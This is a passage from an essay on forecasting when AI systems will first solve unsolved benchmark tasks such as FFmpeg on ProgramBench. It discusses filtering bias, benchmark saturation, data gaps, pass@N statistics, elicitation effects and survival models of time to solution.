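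Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured how much of a filter's effect depends on the particular answers used for filtering. Some builders filter with a panel of models instead of a single one. For example, BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of programming tasks, keeps tasks that fewer than half of its panel solved. Using stored results, Li simulated random panels of eight models and compared a model's score on the surviving tasks when it was on the panel with its score when an outside model took its place. Being on the panel lowered a model's score by about 4 points when Li scored the same answers that had been used for filtering. The penalty was only 1.2 points when Li scored answers to a different prompt format for the same tasks, which had not been used for filtering. Around two thirds of the penalty therefore disappeared with new answers, which suggests that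 much of what the filter picked up was specific to one set of outputs rather than a lasting inability. With panels of 96 models, the penalty on the original answers fell to 0.4 points.

The simplest protection is to use the filtering run only to select tasks and to leave its results out of the record. Once the task set is final, evaluators can rerun the same models on it several times and start the record with those results. If a model solves a task in these reruns, existing models could already solve it, and a forecaster shouldn't credit the solve to the next model.

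Even a strict filter gives little evidence about models that weren't part of it. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) covers legal multiple-choice questions that test builders had filtered so that models couldn't guess the answer from the options alone. With the question hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5, the model used as the filter, scored 20.4% on the surviving items. GPT-5.6, which had no role in the selection, scored 51.5% on the same items, also with the question hidden. The experiment concerns a flaw in test questions, not hard tasks, so the size of the jump doesn't carry over to something like FFmpeg. But it's a good reason not to assume that the next model will fail a task because current models do. Similarly, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on one scale of ability and difficulty, notes that its difficulty estimates for the newest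 benchmarks are probably too high because few models do well on them yet.

Filtering out everything a model can already do also changes what a benchmark covers. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out that this may remove whole skills that the underlying job requires. The benchmark can be left with unusual tasks whose solve dates might not predict much about ordinary work in the same field.

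Builders also favour tasks that a computer can grade. Humanity's Last Exam bars open-ended questions. The original *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) required new, unpublished problems with answers that a program could verify. Epoch accepts only problems with checkable solutions for its Open Problems, and acknowledges that AI may be especially well suited to them. That seems likely, since a system can check its work and try again without waiting for a person, and developers can train on similar tasks at scale. If so, a record made of checkable tasks will give dates that are too early for work that needs human judgement. FFmpeg is a checkable task.

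Forecasters also introduce bias by asking about famous unsolved tasks, because people tend to remember a problem for having resisted many attempts. Bergal lists this as a likely distortion in the conjecture data, and adds that people may better remember old conjectures that were eventually solved. Bloom chose the 68 Erdős conjectures from 652 open ones because they seemed the hardest and most interesting. FFmpeg attracts attention for a similar reason.

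The right comparison group for such a task is every task that looked equally hard at the same time, whatever happened to it later. For FFmpeg, that could be all the ProgramBench tasks on which the best score in May 2026 was below 10%, including those that models have since resolved. Choosing only from the tasks that are still open today would overstate how long such tasks last.

### How often benchmarks saturate

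With few records for individual tasks, it is tempting to fall back on the history of whole benchmarks. The largest recent study is by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who examined 60 text-only benchmarks. They measure saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the expected noise. If those scores are $s_1$ and $s_5$ and the benchmark has $n$ questions, the index is

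$$I=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right],\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt n}}.$$

The index is 1 when the top five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, 14 of them very highly.

That count depends a great deal on one choice in the formula. The ordinary standard error would divide by $n$, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by $\sqrt n$ so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. For example, a benchmark with 500 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 85% has a high index of 0.77. With $n$ in place of $\sqrt n$, its index would be 0.003, in the lowest of the study's five categories. In their sensitivity test, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in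 the same category after this change, though the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count of nearly half.

The index also treats the best score so far as the benchmark's ceiling, so a benchmark on which five models tied at 10% would count as fully saturated. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and call it stagnation, which may end when a new type of model arrives. But a forecaster can't infer first solves from the index, since a benchmark with hardly any solved tasks could score as high as one with hardly any unsolved tasks.

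Age alone was only weakly associated with saturation. Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, and the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that considered several properties together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. However, the effect of the number of questions is partly arithmetic, because more questions mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the index even if the scores don't change.

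The study is a snapshot, so it shows whether each benchmark was saturated when the data were collected, but not when it became saturated. It would therefore probably be wrong to read the two percentages as points on a survival curve and conclude that benchmarks either saturate within two years or last for a very long time. Newer benchmarks have also been used to test much stronger models from the start, which would make them saturate at a younger age. The selection rules may also have excluded some older benchmarks that saturated early. Every benchmark needed a reasonably current leaderboard, and those taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, but developers tend to stop reporting benchmarks that no longer distinguish their models.

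Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test data, and conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. But they had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. If private benchmarks saturated at the overall rate of 48%, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated, so even that result wouldn't have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The study gives no good reason to expect a private benchmark to last longer, but it can't rule out a large benefit from secrecy.

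### Gaps in the public data

Forecasters who do more than count solves often try to relate them to something that grows steadily, such as the computing power used to train each model. Costa (2026) set out to build such a forecast in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* but found that the public data could not support it. The resulting audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, of which 35 are open-weight and 27 are closed, meaning that the developer doesn't release the model's weights.

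| | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| In the audit | 27 | 35 |
| With an estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

Few systems have both kinds of data. Costa found no compute estimate for any of the closed systems released in 2026, which are the systems most likely to produce the next first solves. The gaps depend on what developers choose to disclose, so they are far from random. A forecaster who drops the incomplete rows and fits a line to the remaining seven systems is mostly describing older closed models. Release dates are usually safer for dating first solves, because they are public for nearly every system.

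The capability measurements are concentrated as well. Of the 71 substantive quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73.2%) come from METR's time horizon programme. Costa calculates that the results are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 sources of equal size. METR provides a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 systems, which would account for all 52 of its results. These results share the same tasks, scoring rules and statistical model, so an error in any of these could shift the whole series.

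Costa describes the collection as "an audit sample, not a census". The systems were chosen for their historical importance or because the planned comparison of compute and capability needed them, and at least four known systems are missing. METR's 73.2% is therefore a share of this collection and not of all AI evaluation. A sample built around individual benchmark tasks would include far more results from leaderboards such as those for ProgramBench and SWE-bench. The lack of compute figures for recent closed models is harder to attribute to the choice of sample, since a different selection wouldn't make developers publish them.

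Revising a benchmark can also make earlier results hard to compare with later ones. METR replaced version 1.0 of its time horizon measure with version 1.1, and Costa compared the seven systems with results on both. A doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to growth by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one (95% interval 2.0 to 2.6). Anyone who joined the two series end to end would mistake part of that difference for faster progress. Seven systems are too few to measure the conversion well, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a one-to-one relationship would take about 31 systems. Evaluators could make the record much more useful by running a few dozen older systems on the new version before retiring the old one.

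## Measuring how close a task is: repeated attempts and elicitation

In a list of first solves, a task is "unsolved" whether the best system would complete it once in 50 runs or never. The system could solve the first kind of task next week if someone keeps running it, but solving the second kind requires a better system or set-up. Repeated attempts help distinguish the two, provided each attempt gives the system a fair chance.

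### What a string of failures rules out

If each run independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded. After 132 failures the success rate could still be about 2.3%, and at that rate another 100 runs would have a 90% chance of producing at least one success.

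Evaluators usually make far fewer than 132 runs. METR makes six per task, and six failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 39%. Lowering that upper bound to below 1% takes 299 failures. At the $300-per-run budget in *FrontierMath Erdős*, those runs would cost about $90,000 for one system on one task.

The bound is also of little use for predicting the next model's success rate, especially on long tasks. Epoch AI offers a crude model in which a problem takes $k$ steps and the system gets each one right with probability $q$, so a run succeeds with probability $q^k$. With ten steps and $q=0.5$, the success rate is about 0.1%, and a system needs 709 runs for an even chance of at least one success. If its successor gets each step right 70% of the time, the rate rises to 2.8%, and at 90% it is 35%. Under this model, one system could fail 132 times in a row and the next succeed within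 a few tries, although the calculation leaves out real agents' ability to notice and repair some of their mistakes.

### Success rates differ between tasks

Pooling runs from similar tasks to get a tighter bound works badly, because even tasks of similar length have very different success rates. METR looked at tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate had been 50% on every task, six runs would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of tasks.

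If GPT-5 fails one of these tasks six times in a row, the task is probably among the third that it always fails. Someone who knew only the 50% average would instead treat the six failures as a 1-in-64 fluke and give the seventh run a 50% chance of success.

To calculate pass@N properly, let $f(p)$ be the distribution of single-run success rates across a benchmark's tasks. A task with rate $p$ survives $N$ runs with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the expected unsolved share is

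$$U(N)=\int_0^1(1-p)^N f(p)\,dp,\qquad \text{pass@}N=1-U(N).$$

The table shows $U(N)$ for three invented benchmarks on which a single run succeeds 10% of the time on average. In the first, every task has a 10% success rate. In the other two, success rates vary by task and follow beta distributions, which cover values between 0 and 1. Their parameters are (0.5, 4.5) and (0.1, 0.9).

| Runs per task | Unsolved, all rates equal | Unsolved, some rates near zero | Unsolved, many rates near zero |
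|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% | 74% |
| 100 | nearly 0 | 20% | 59% |
| 1,000 | nearly 0 | 7% | 47% |

How quickly the unsolved share shrinks with more runs depends on how many tasks have success rates near zero. After $N$ runs, most tasks with rates well above $1/N$ have been solved and most with rates well below it have not, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of tasks with rates below $1/N$. If the density of rates $p$ near zero has the form $Cp^{b-1}$, the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to $N^{-b}$. Doubling the number of runs then solves 29% of the remaining tasks when $b$ is 0.5, but only 7% when $b$ is 0.1.

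Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved the exact version of this result. They also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law across the benchmark implies a density of this form near zero. They wanted to explain why Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), who sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem in *Large Language Monkeys*, often found a power law across a whole benchmark. On any single problem, the chance of continued failure should fall exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential fall on individual mathematics problems and harmful prompts. The overall curve fell more slowly because the benchmarks mixed easy problems with a few extremely hard ones.

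Repeated attempts can greatly increase the number of tasks a model solves. Brown and colleagues tested an open-weight model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt result by any system was 43%. But more attempts don't always help. In the same study, the Pythia models solved no problems in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

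Some tasks will also stay unsolved however many times the system tries, because they are broken or need something the system lacks. In one of Brown and colleagues' experiments, a model never reached 100% on a set of school mathematics problems because one answer key was wrong. A few dozen runs can't distinguish tasks like these from tasks with a tiny success rate. Someone with enough money can eventually solve the tasks with a tiny success rate by running more attempts, but the others need a better system or a repaired task.

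Evaluators don't need separate experiments for each value of $N$. If $c$ of $n$ runs on a task succeed, the chance that a random selection of $N$ runs contains at least one success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N}.$$

The average over tasks is an unbiased estimate of pass@N for any $N$ up to $n$. Estimating it for larger $N$ requires an assumption about the shape of $f(p)$ near zero, where the data consist entirely of failures. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the number of successes per task, so a task with no successes is treated as having a low but unknown success rate. On synthetic data, their method estimated the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the error of the usual straight-line fit.

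Such a distribution also gives a better forecast for a single task than the upper bound does. A task that has failed 132 times would have a 24% chance of being solved in the next 100 runs if it came from the second invented benchmark, and about a 5% chance if it came from the third. The upper bound on that chance was 90%. The bound is useful to someone who needs to rule out a solve, but the lower figures are more useful for judging whether to expect one.

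Brown and colleagues also plotted the share of problems solved against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale. Within a family of models, the curves had similar shapes and differed mainly in horizontal position, so a stronger model needed only a few attempts to solve the same share that took a weaker one many. If the same is true of long agentic tasks, and today's best model completes a task once in 200 runs, its successor will probably complete it fairly often. Their evidence comes from small models on mathematics and competitive programming, so it is only weak evidence about a task like FFmpeg.

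### Epoch AI's repeated runs on FrontierMath

In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to find out how much of FrontierMath existing models could solve. It ran GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the benchmark's main set, 32 times.

| Runs per problem | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
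| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling of the number of runs added about one percentage point less than the one before. If that pattern continued, going to 64 runs would add half a point and further runs would add nothing, so Epoch guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. It acknowledged that a curve with no ceiling could look the same if it grew slowly enough. But a smooth tail of low success rates alone doesn't easily explain the flattening. A beta distribution that matches the first two rows predicts 52% after 32 runs, six points more than GPT-5 achieved, which suggests that GPT-5's success rate is at or very near zero on a block of problems.

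As a check, Epoch drew ten unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 on each 100 more times. It solved none of them. Only the 100 new runs are a fresh test, because Epoch drew the ten from problems that had already gone unsolved in 32 runs. The upper bound on the solve rate for each problem is therefore 3%, rather than the 2.3% that all 132 runs would give.

Ten problems are also a small sample. Epoch drew them from the 125 that no system had ever solved. If another 100 runs would have solved 31 of the 125, a random ten would still have missed all 31 about 5% of the time, so the check can't rule out a further gain of 11 points. The sample also excluded problems that GPT-5 had failed 32 times but some other system had solved, and those were probably the most likely to be solved next. Epoch concluded that another 100 runs would not uncover a "gold mine" of solvable problems. That is probably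 right, but they could still produce a modest gain.

Epoch then pooled the GPT-5 runs with 95 runs of other systems, which brought the total to 165 solved problems, or 57%. Epoch sorted the runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 problems were solved by at least two groups. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other group had solved, while 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can browse the web, solved 14 such problems. A few runs in each of several different set-ups seem to be a better way to find out which problems are within reach than dozens of runs in one.

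Epoch's 70% cap was a guess based on these figures. Epoch added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and another 6 for all other systems. It assumed that the other systems could still solve as many new problems as ChatGPT Agent, and that the new solves wouldn't overlap. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, that left about 20% that were sound but that these systems couldn't solve.

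### What happened to the problems out of reach

The cap applied only to the models of October 2025, so later models could exceed it without proving it wrong. A forecaster wants to know whether the problems above the cap took long to solve.

The evidence for Tiers 1–3 is thin. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. That is about 145 problems, and some system had already solved 165, so the whole gain could have come from solving those problems more reliably. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June revision corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers (43%), whereas Epoch's cap had allowed for errors in only 10%. Some of the problems that looked out of reach were very likely wrong, and extra runs would not have shown which. Rerunning the 2025 models on the corrected problems would be the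 cleanest way to identify them.

Tier 4, the hardest set, has a better record. By October 2025, AI systems had solved nine of its 48 private problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The total reached 17 in January 2026 and 20 after the tests of GPT-5.4. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the last unsolved problem still in the set.

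Part of the final jump came from the June revision, which corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. But even if all 19 had been among the 28 still unsolved after GPT-5.4, models solved at least nine others between then and September.

So Epoch's method was informative about what more runs of the same models would achieve, but a poor guide to how long the other problems would stay unsolved. It does help predict the order in which problems are solved. In one run on Tier 4 in January, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that earlier systems had solved at least once (85%), but only four of the other 35 (11%), according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Even one success by any system is a strong sign that the next model will solve the task too.

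### Tools, scaffolds, budgets and prompts

All of these success rates depend on elicitation, the effort put into drawing out a model's best performance. Its effects are hard to separate from luck. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in OpenAI's web app and six in Epoch's scaffold, but it solved only four in both. With one run in each, we can't tell whether the set-up or chance caused the difference.

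The best-known gap dates from early 2025, when OpenAI reported that its o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt with a Python tool, while Epoch's own test gave 11%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch as suggesting that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power during the test, or a different selection of problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, later said that OpenAI had used much longer reasoning than ordinary users could get. If a rule requires a publicly available model, a solve that depended on such a setting would not count until the public could use that setting.

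ChatGPT Agent solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other system in Epoch's study solved, most likely because of web search. It was the only system with a search tool, and some of the problems depend on obscure results. But it was also a different model, so this isn't a controlled comparison. GPT-5.4 Pro is a clearer example. It solved a Tier 4 problem that no system had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

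*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports a controlled comparison of two scaffolds using the same model. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The standard scaffold's best score was 62.7%, at the maximum reasoning setting. The other scaffold scored 98.6% at that setting and 99.9% at its best setting. At the low setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The better scaffold also cost less at every setting. Someone who saw only the standard results would have thought the benchmark was still far from solved.

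In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did no better with their developers' own coding scaffolds than with METR's default ones. One of the defaults is a very simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Plausibly, scaffolds matter most when the default deprives a model of something it relies on, such as its earlier reasoning, and much less once the scaffold meets those basic needs.

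Using a scaffold can also mean spending more. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave ten problems to GPT-6 Astra alone and to ProofCouncil, a scaffold built on Astra. Astra alone solved seven for $36, and ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. For $1,888, Astra alone could have attempted the whole set about 52 times, which might have done as well. The difference of two problems could also be chance.

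Token budgets matter most for the tasks this kind of forecast is about. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One of its simulated cyberattacks would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a failure at 10 million would have shown only that the budget was too small.

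The token budget also affects the apparent speed of progress. With 50 million tokens per attempt, the time horizon on AISI's cyber tasks doubled every 40 to 50 days, compared with 67 to 91 days at a much lower budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the lower budget understated their ability more than that of older models.

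The effect of expert prompting is the hardest to isolate. Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro on its Open Problems and got no solutions. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two outside users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, then got the same model to solve one. Epoch later found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could all solve it at least some of the time in Epoch's own general-purpose scaffold. Several public models could therefore already solve the problem while it still counted as unsolved. Because they could do so in a general-purpose scaffold, the users' skill may have mattered less than having more people try.

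### How elicitation distorts a series of dates

Better elicitation can bring a first solve forward without a new model. For example, Epoch ran GPT-5.4 ten extra times on Tier 4, and one of those runs solved a problem that no system had solved before. It is therefore better to treat major new scaffolds, large budget increases and bursts of public attention, as well as model releases, as events that can cause solves.

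When evaluators test models only lightly, they record first solves too late and credit a later model with an ability its predecessor already had. Testing only the newest system adds to the problem. Newer models did worse than older ones on about 10% to 30% of AISI's tasks, so the first system able to complete a task may be one that evaluators have stopped running.

The worst distortion occurs when evaluators change the amount of effort partway through a series. In the second invented benchmark, increasing the runs per task from 10 to 100 raises the share of tasks solved from 45% to 80% with the same model. If evaluators made that change in the same month as a model release, readers would attribute the gain to the new model, and anyone who extended the trend would forecast the remaining solves too early. If budgets stay fixed while tasks get longer, forecasts come too late, because the hardest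 tasks seem too difficult for systems that never had enough tokens to finish them.

### A protocol for recording effort

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, every model gets the same problems, scaffold and budget, and no human help. This makes the models comparable, but it can miss first solves that take more effort. A record meant for forecasting needs both a standard test and a separate search for the best possible result.

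1. Choose the scaffold, tools and prompts on separate practice tasks, as METR does, and then freeze them. Tuning them on the target task turns the evaluator's own insight into part of the result.
2. Give every system the same number of runs on every task, and publish successes and completed runs for each task, not just the average. Six successes in six runs on half the tasks and three in six on all of them are very different results with the same score.
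3. Log the settings that each run really used. Epoch meant to run GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, but a bug set it to medium.
4. Mark runs that hit a token, time or step limit as cut off, and repeat some of them with ten times the budget. If the extra budget produces successes, the original failures say little about ability.
5. Draw a random sample from all the tasks that a system never solved, including those that other systems have solved, and run it many more times on each. This shows whether the zeros hide a tail of low success rates.
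6. When the scaffold or budget changes, run at least one older model in the new set-up and the new model in the old one. Without both, nobody can separate better models from better elicitation.
7. When outsiders report a solve, record their prompts, their cost and how many attempts they made, or write "unknown". Then test the same model, and several others, in the standard set-up.

By these standards, the early failures on FFmpeg are weak evidence, because Yang and colleagues stopped each run after six hours at most, compared with seven days in MirrorCode. Even three full-length failures by one system would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 63%. A forecaster should give the early failures much less weight than a handful of recent runs with a large budget, and should check whether the failed runs finished or ran out of time.

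## Fitting survival models to unsolved tasks

The Kaplan–Meier curve for the ten invented tasks stopped at month 20, when the last two left the record. A forecast past that point needs a formula for the hazard, and the simplest formula is a constant. The tasks spent 105 months under observation in total, 35 for the five that fell and 70 for the five that didn't. The best estimate of a constant hazard is the number of solves divided by that total:

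$$\hat\lambda=\frac{5}{105}\approx 0.048\ \text{per month},\qquad S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The median time to solution is $\ln 2/\hat\lambda$, or 14.6 months, close to the Kaplan–Meier median of 14 months. An unsolved task has a 44% chance of being solved within the next year, however long it has been open.

This assumes that every task has the same hazard, that the hazard does not change with the task's age or the date, that tasks are solved independently, and that all of them can be solved. Even if every assumption held, five solves are so few that the 95% interval for the hazard would run from 0.015 to 0.111, which implies a 17% to 74% chance of a solve within a year.

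More elaborate models relax these assumptions one at a time, and each adds at least one parameter to estimate. No published study appears to have fitted them to the dates when individual benchmark tasks were first solved.

### Hazards that change with age or differ between tasks

The Weibull model lets the hazard rise or fall as a task gets older:

$$S(t)=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^k\right],\qquad h(t)=\frac{k}{s}\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{k-1}.$$

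The scale $s$ sets how long tasks last, and the shape $k$ sets whether the hazard rises over time ($k>1$), falls ($k<1$) or stays constant ($k=1$). The best fit to the ten tasks has $k=1.29$, but the 95% interval for $k$ runs from about 0.5 to 2.4, so the data are consistent with either a rising or a falling hazard. If a task is still open at month 20, the best fit gives a 60% chance that it will be solved in the next year, while the two ends of the interval give about 19% and 96%.

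Covariates are measured features of a task, such as its length in lines of code. The Cox model uses them to scale a baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ that all tasks share:

$$h_i(t)=h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x_i}.$$

When a task is solved, the probability that it is task $i$, out of all the tasks that were open just before, is $e^{\beta x_i}$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over those tasks. We choose the $\beta$ that makes the observed sequence of solves most likely. The baseline hazard cancels out of the fraction, so we don't have to assume a shape for it.

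Suppose each doubling in the size of a program multiplies the hazard by 0.7. FFmpeg has 486,000 lines, about six doublings more than a 7,600-line program, so its hazard would be 0.12 times as high. If the smaller program had a 44% chance of being solved within a year, FFmpeg would have a 6.5% chance.

The Cox model is better at ranking open tasks by how soon they are likely to be solved than at predicting when they will be solved. Predicting a date requires the baseline hazard, which can be estimated from the data only up to the last observation. The model also needs many solved tasks, since a common rule of thumb is ten per covariate. For whole benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues' regression separated saturated from unsaturated benchmarks almost perfectly, with a median score of about 0.98 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. But that regression classifies benchmarks at one moment, and a covariate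 that identifies which benchmarks are saturated may be much less useful for predicting when the others will be.

### A hazard for each model release

Since a single release can bring dozens of solves, it often makes sense to replace months with releases. Let $h_{ij}$ be the chance that release $j$ solves task $i$, given that every earlier release failed. The chance that the task survives $J$ releases is

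$$S_i(J)=\prod_{j=1}^{J}(1-h_{ij}),\qquad \ln[-\ln(1-h_{ij})]=\alpha_j+\beta x_i.$$

The second formula is the discrete version of the Cox model. Each release has its own $\alpha_j$, which applies to every task, so a strong release raises every task's chance of being solved.

Suppose half of all releases solve 5% of open tasks and the other half solve 35%. With 100 tasks open, a release solves 20 on average. A model that treats tasks as independent would predict between 12 and 28 solves, but the actual number would nearly always be around 5 or around 35. The chance that one release solves a given task is 20% whether or not the model treats tasks as independent. However, the independent model overstates how precisely that 20% is known, because a hundred tasks observed over four releases supply only four observations of the release effect $\alpha_j$.

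This number can change quickly. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.5 resolved one task and Claude Opus 5.5 resolved 37. A forecaster who averaged the effects of earlier releases would have been badly wrong about Opus 5.5. Extrapolating the upward trend would have been more sensible, though there were hardly enough releases to estimate its slope.

### Frailty and tasks that never fall

Covariates never capture everything that makes a task hard, and statisticians call the effect of the unmeasured factors *frailty*. The term comes from studies of death rates, and here being solved corresponds to death, so a high-frailty task is easy to solve. The 100 tasks from the opening example, half with a 20% chance of being solved each month and half with a 2% chance, show how frailty affects a two-year record of solves.

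| Month | Easier tasks still open | Harder tasks still open | Average hazard in the next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 11% |
| 6 | 13 | 44 | 6.1% |
| 12 | 3 | 39 | 3.4% |
| 24 | fewer than 1 | 31 | 2.1% |

Each task's hazard is constant over time, yet a Weibull model fitted to the combined totals would have $k$ below 1. Applying the starting average hazard of 11% per month to a task still unsolved at month 12 would give it a 75% chance of being solved in the next year. The correct figure is 27% for a randomly chosen survivor and 22% for a task the forecaster knows to be one of the harder ones.

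With many levels of difficulty, the usual choice is to multiply each task's hazard $\lambda$ by a random factor that follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance $v$. Then

$$S(t)=(1+v\lambda t)^{-1/v},\qquad \text{average hazard}=\frac{\lambda}{1+v\lambda t}.$$

When $v$ is 1, a task that has been open for a long time $t$ has about an even chance of staying unsolved for another $t$. This is an example of the Lindy effect, in which the longer something has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. Here the effect arises only because easier tasks tend to be solved first, so the tasks still open tend to be the harder ones.

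In the extreme case, a fraction of the tasks is unsolvable and has a hazard of zero. Adding such a fraction to the ten-task example changes the forecast enormously but has little effect on the fit.

| Model fitted to the ten tasks | Likelihood relative to a constant hazard | Chance that a task open at month 20 falls in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1 | 44% |
| Weibull, $k=1.29$ | 1.2 | 60% |
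| 40% unsolvable, constant hazard of 0.095 for the rest | 0.8 | 12% |

The forecaster can't choose between these models from the dates alone and needs other evidence, such as an audit of the task. An audit of FFmpeg should be reassuring, because the original program exists and any test it fails doesn't count under the resolution statement. The 12% model would therefore be a strange choice. Most of the remaining doubt is about frailty, because FFmpeg is one of the hardest tasks in its benchmark.

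### Which clock the hazard runs on

A survival model can assume a constant hazard per month, per release or per unit of AI ability. These assumptions give the same forecasts as long as releases come at a steady pace and bring steady gains. Suppose that for two years a developer released a model every six months, and each model added one unit of measured ability and solved 10% of the tasks still open. In the third year, the developer releases a model every two months, and each adds two units.

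| Clock | What the third year contains | Chance that an open task falls |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 12 months, as much as in earlier years | 19% |
| Model releases | 6 releases instead of 2 | 47% |
| Measured ability | 12 units instead of 2 | 72% |

A hazard estimated in calendar time is too low here because it averages over past months when progress was slower. The error is large even when progress speeds up smoothly. If the true hazard doubles every six months, its average over a two-year record is about a third of today's hazard, and its average over the coming year is more than twice today's. The constant-hazard estimate is then too low by a factor of 6.4, so a task estimated to have a 10% chance of being solved within the year actually has a 49% chance.

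Each of the other clocks has its own drawback. Counting releases requires a rule for which releases are major and a forecast of how many will come. Measuring ability requires a scale that stays valid as models improve. *BRIDGE* (2026), for example, estimates task difficulty and model ability from the models' results alone, then converts difficulty into human working time. It reports that the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every six months. A forecaster using an ability clock has to extend a trend like this one, but the trend is estimated from many models and tasks, while a record of first solves may contain only a few useful dates.

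The most defensible survival model probably combines a chance of success at each AI release, which depends on the gain in measured ability, with a small monthly hazard between releases for solves that come from better scaffolds or more attempts.

### Survival over the length of a task

Other papers also apply survival analysis to AI agents, but their hazards are easy to confuse with the ones above. They model failure during a run, and measure time in the minutes a human would need for the task. A hazard of 1% per minute in these papers does not give the chance that someone will solve the task this month.

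Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

$$p(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This is what one would expect if a task were a chain of steps and any failed step ended the run. The model predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord compared exponential curves with METR's data on 170 tasks without a formal test and called the result suggestive.

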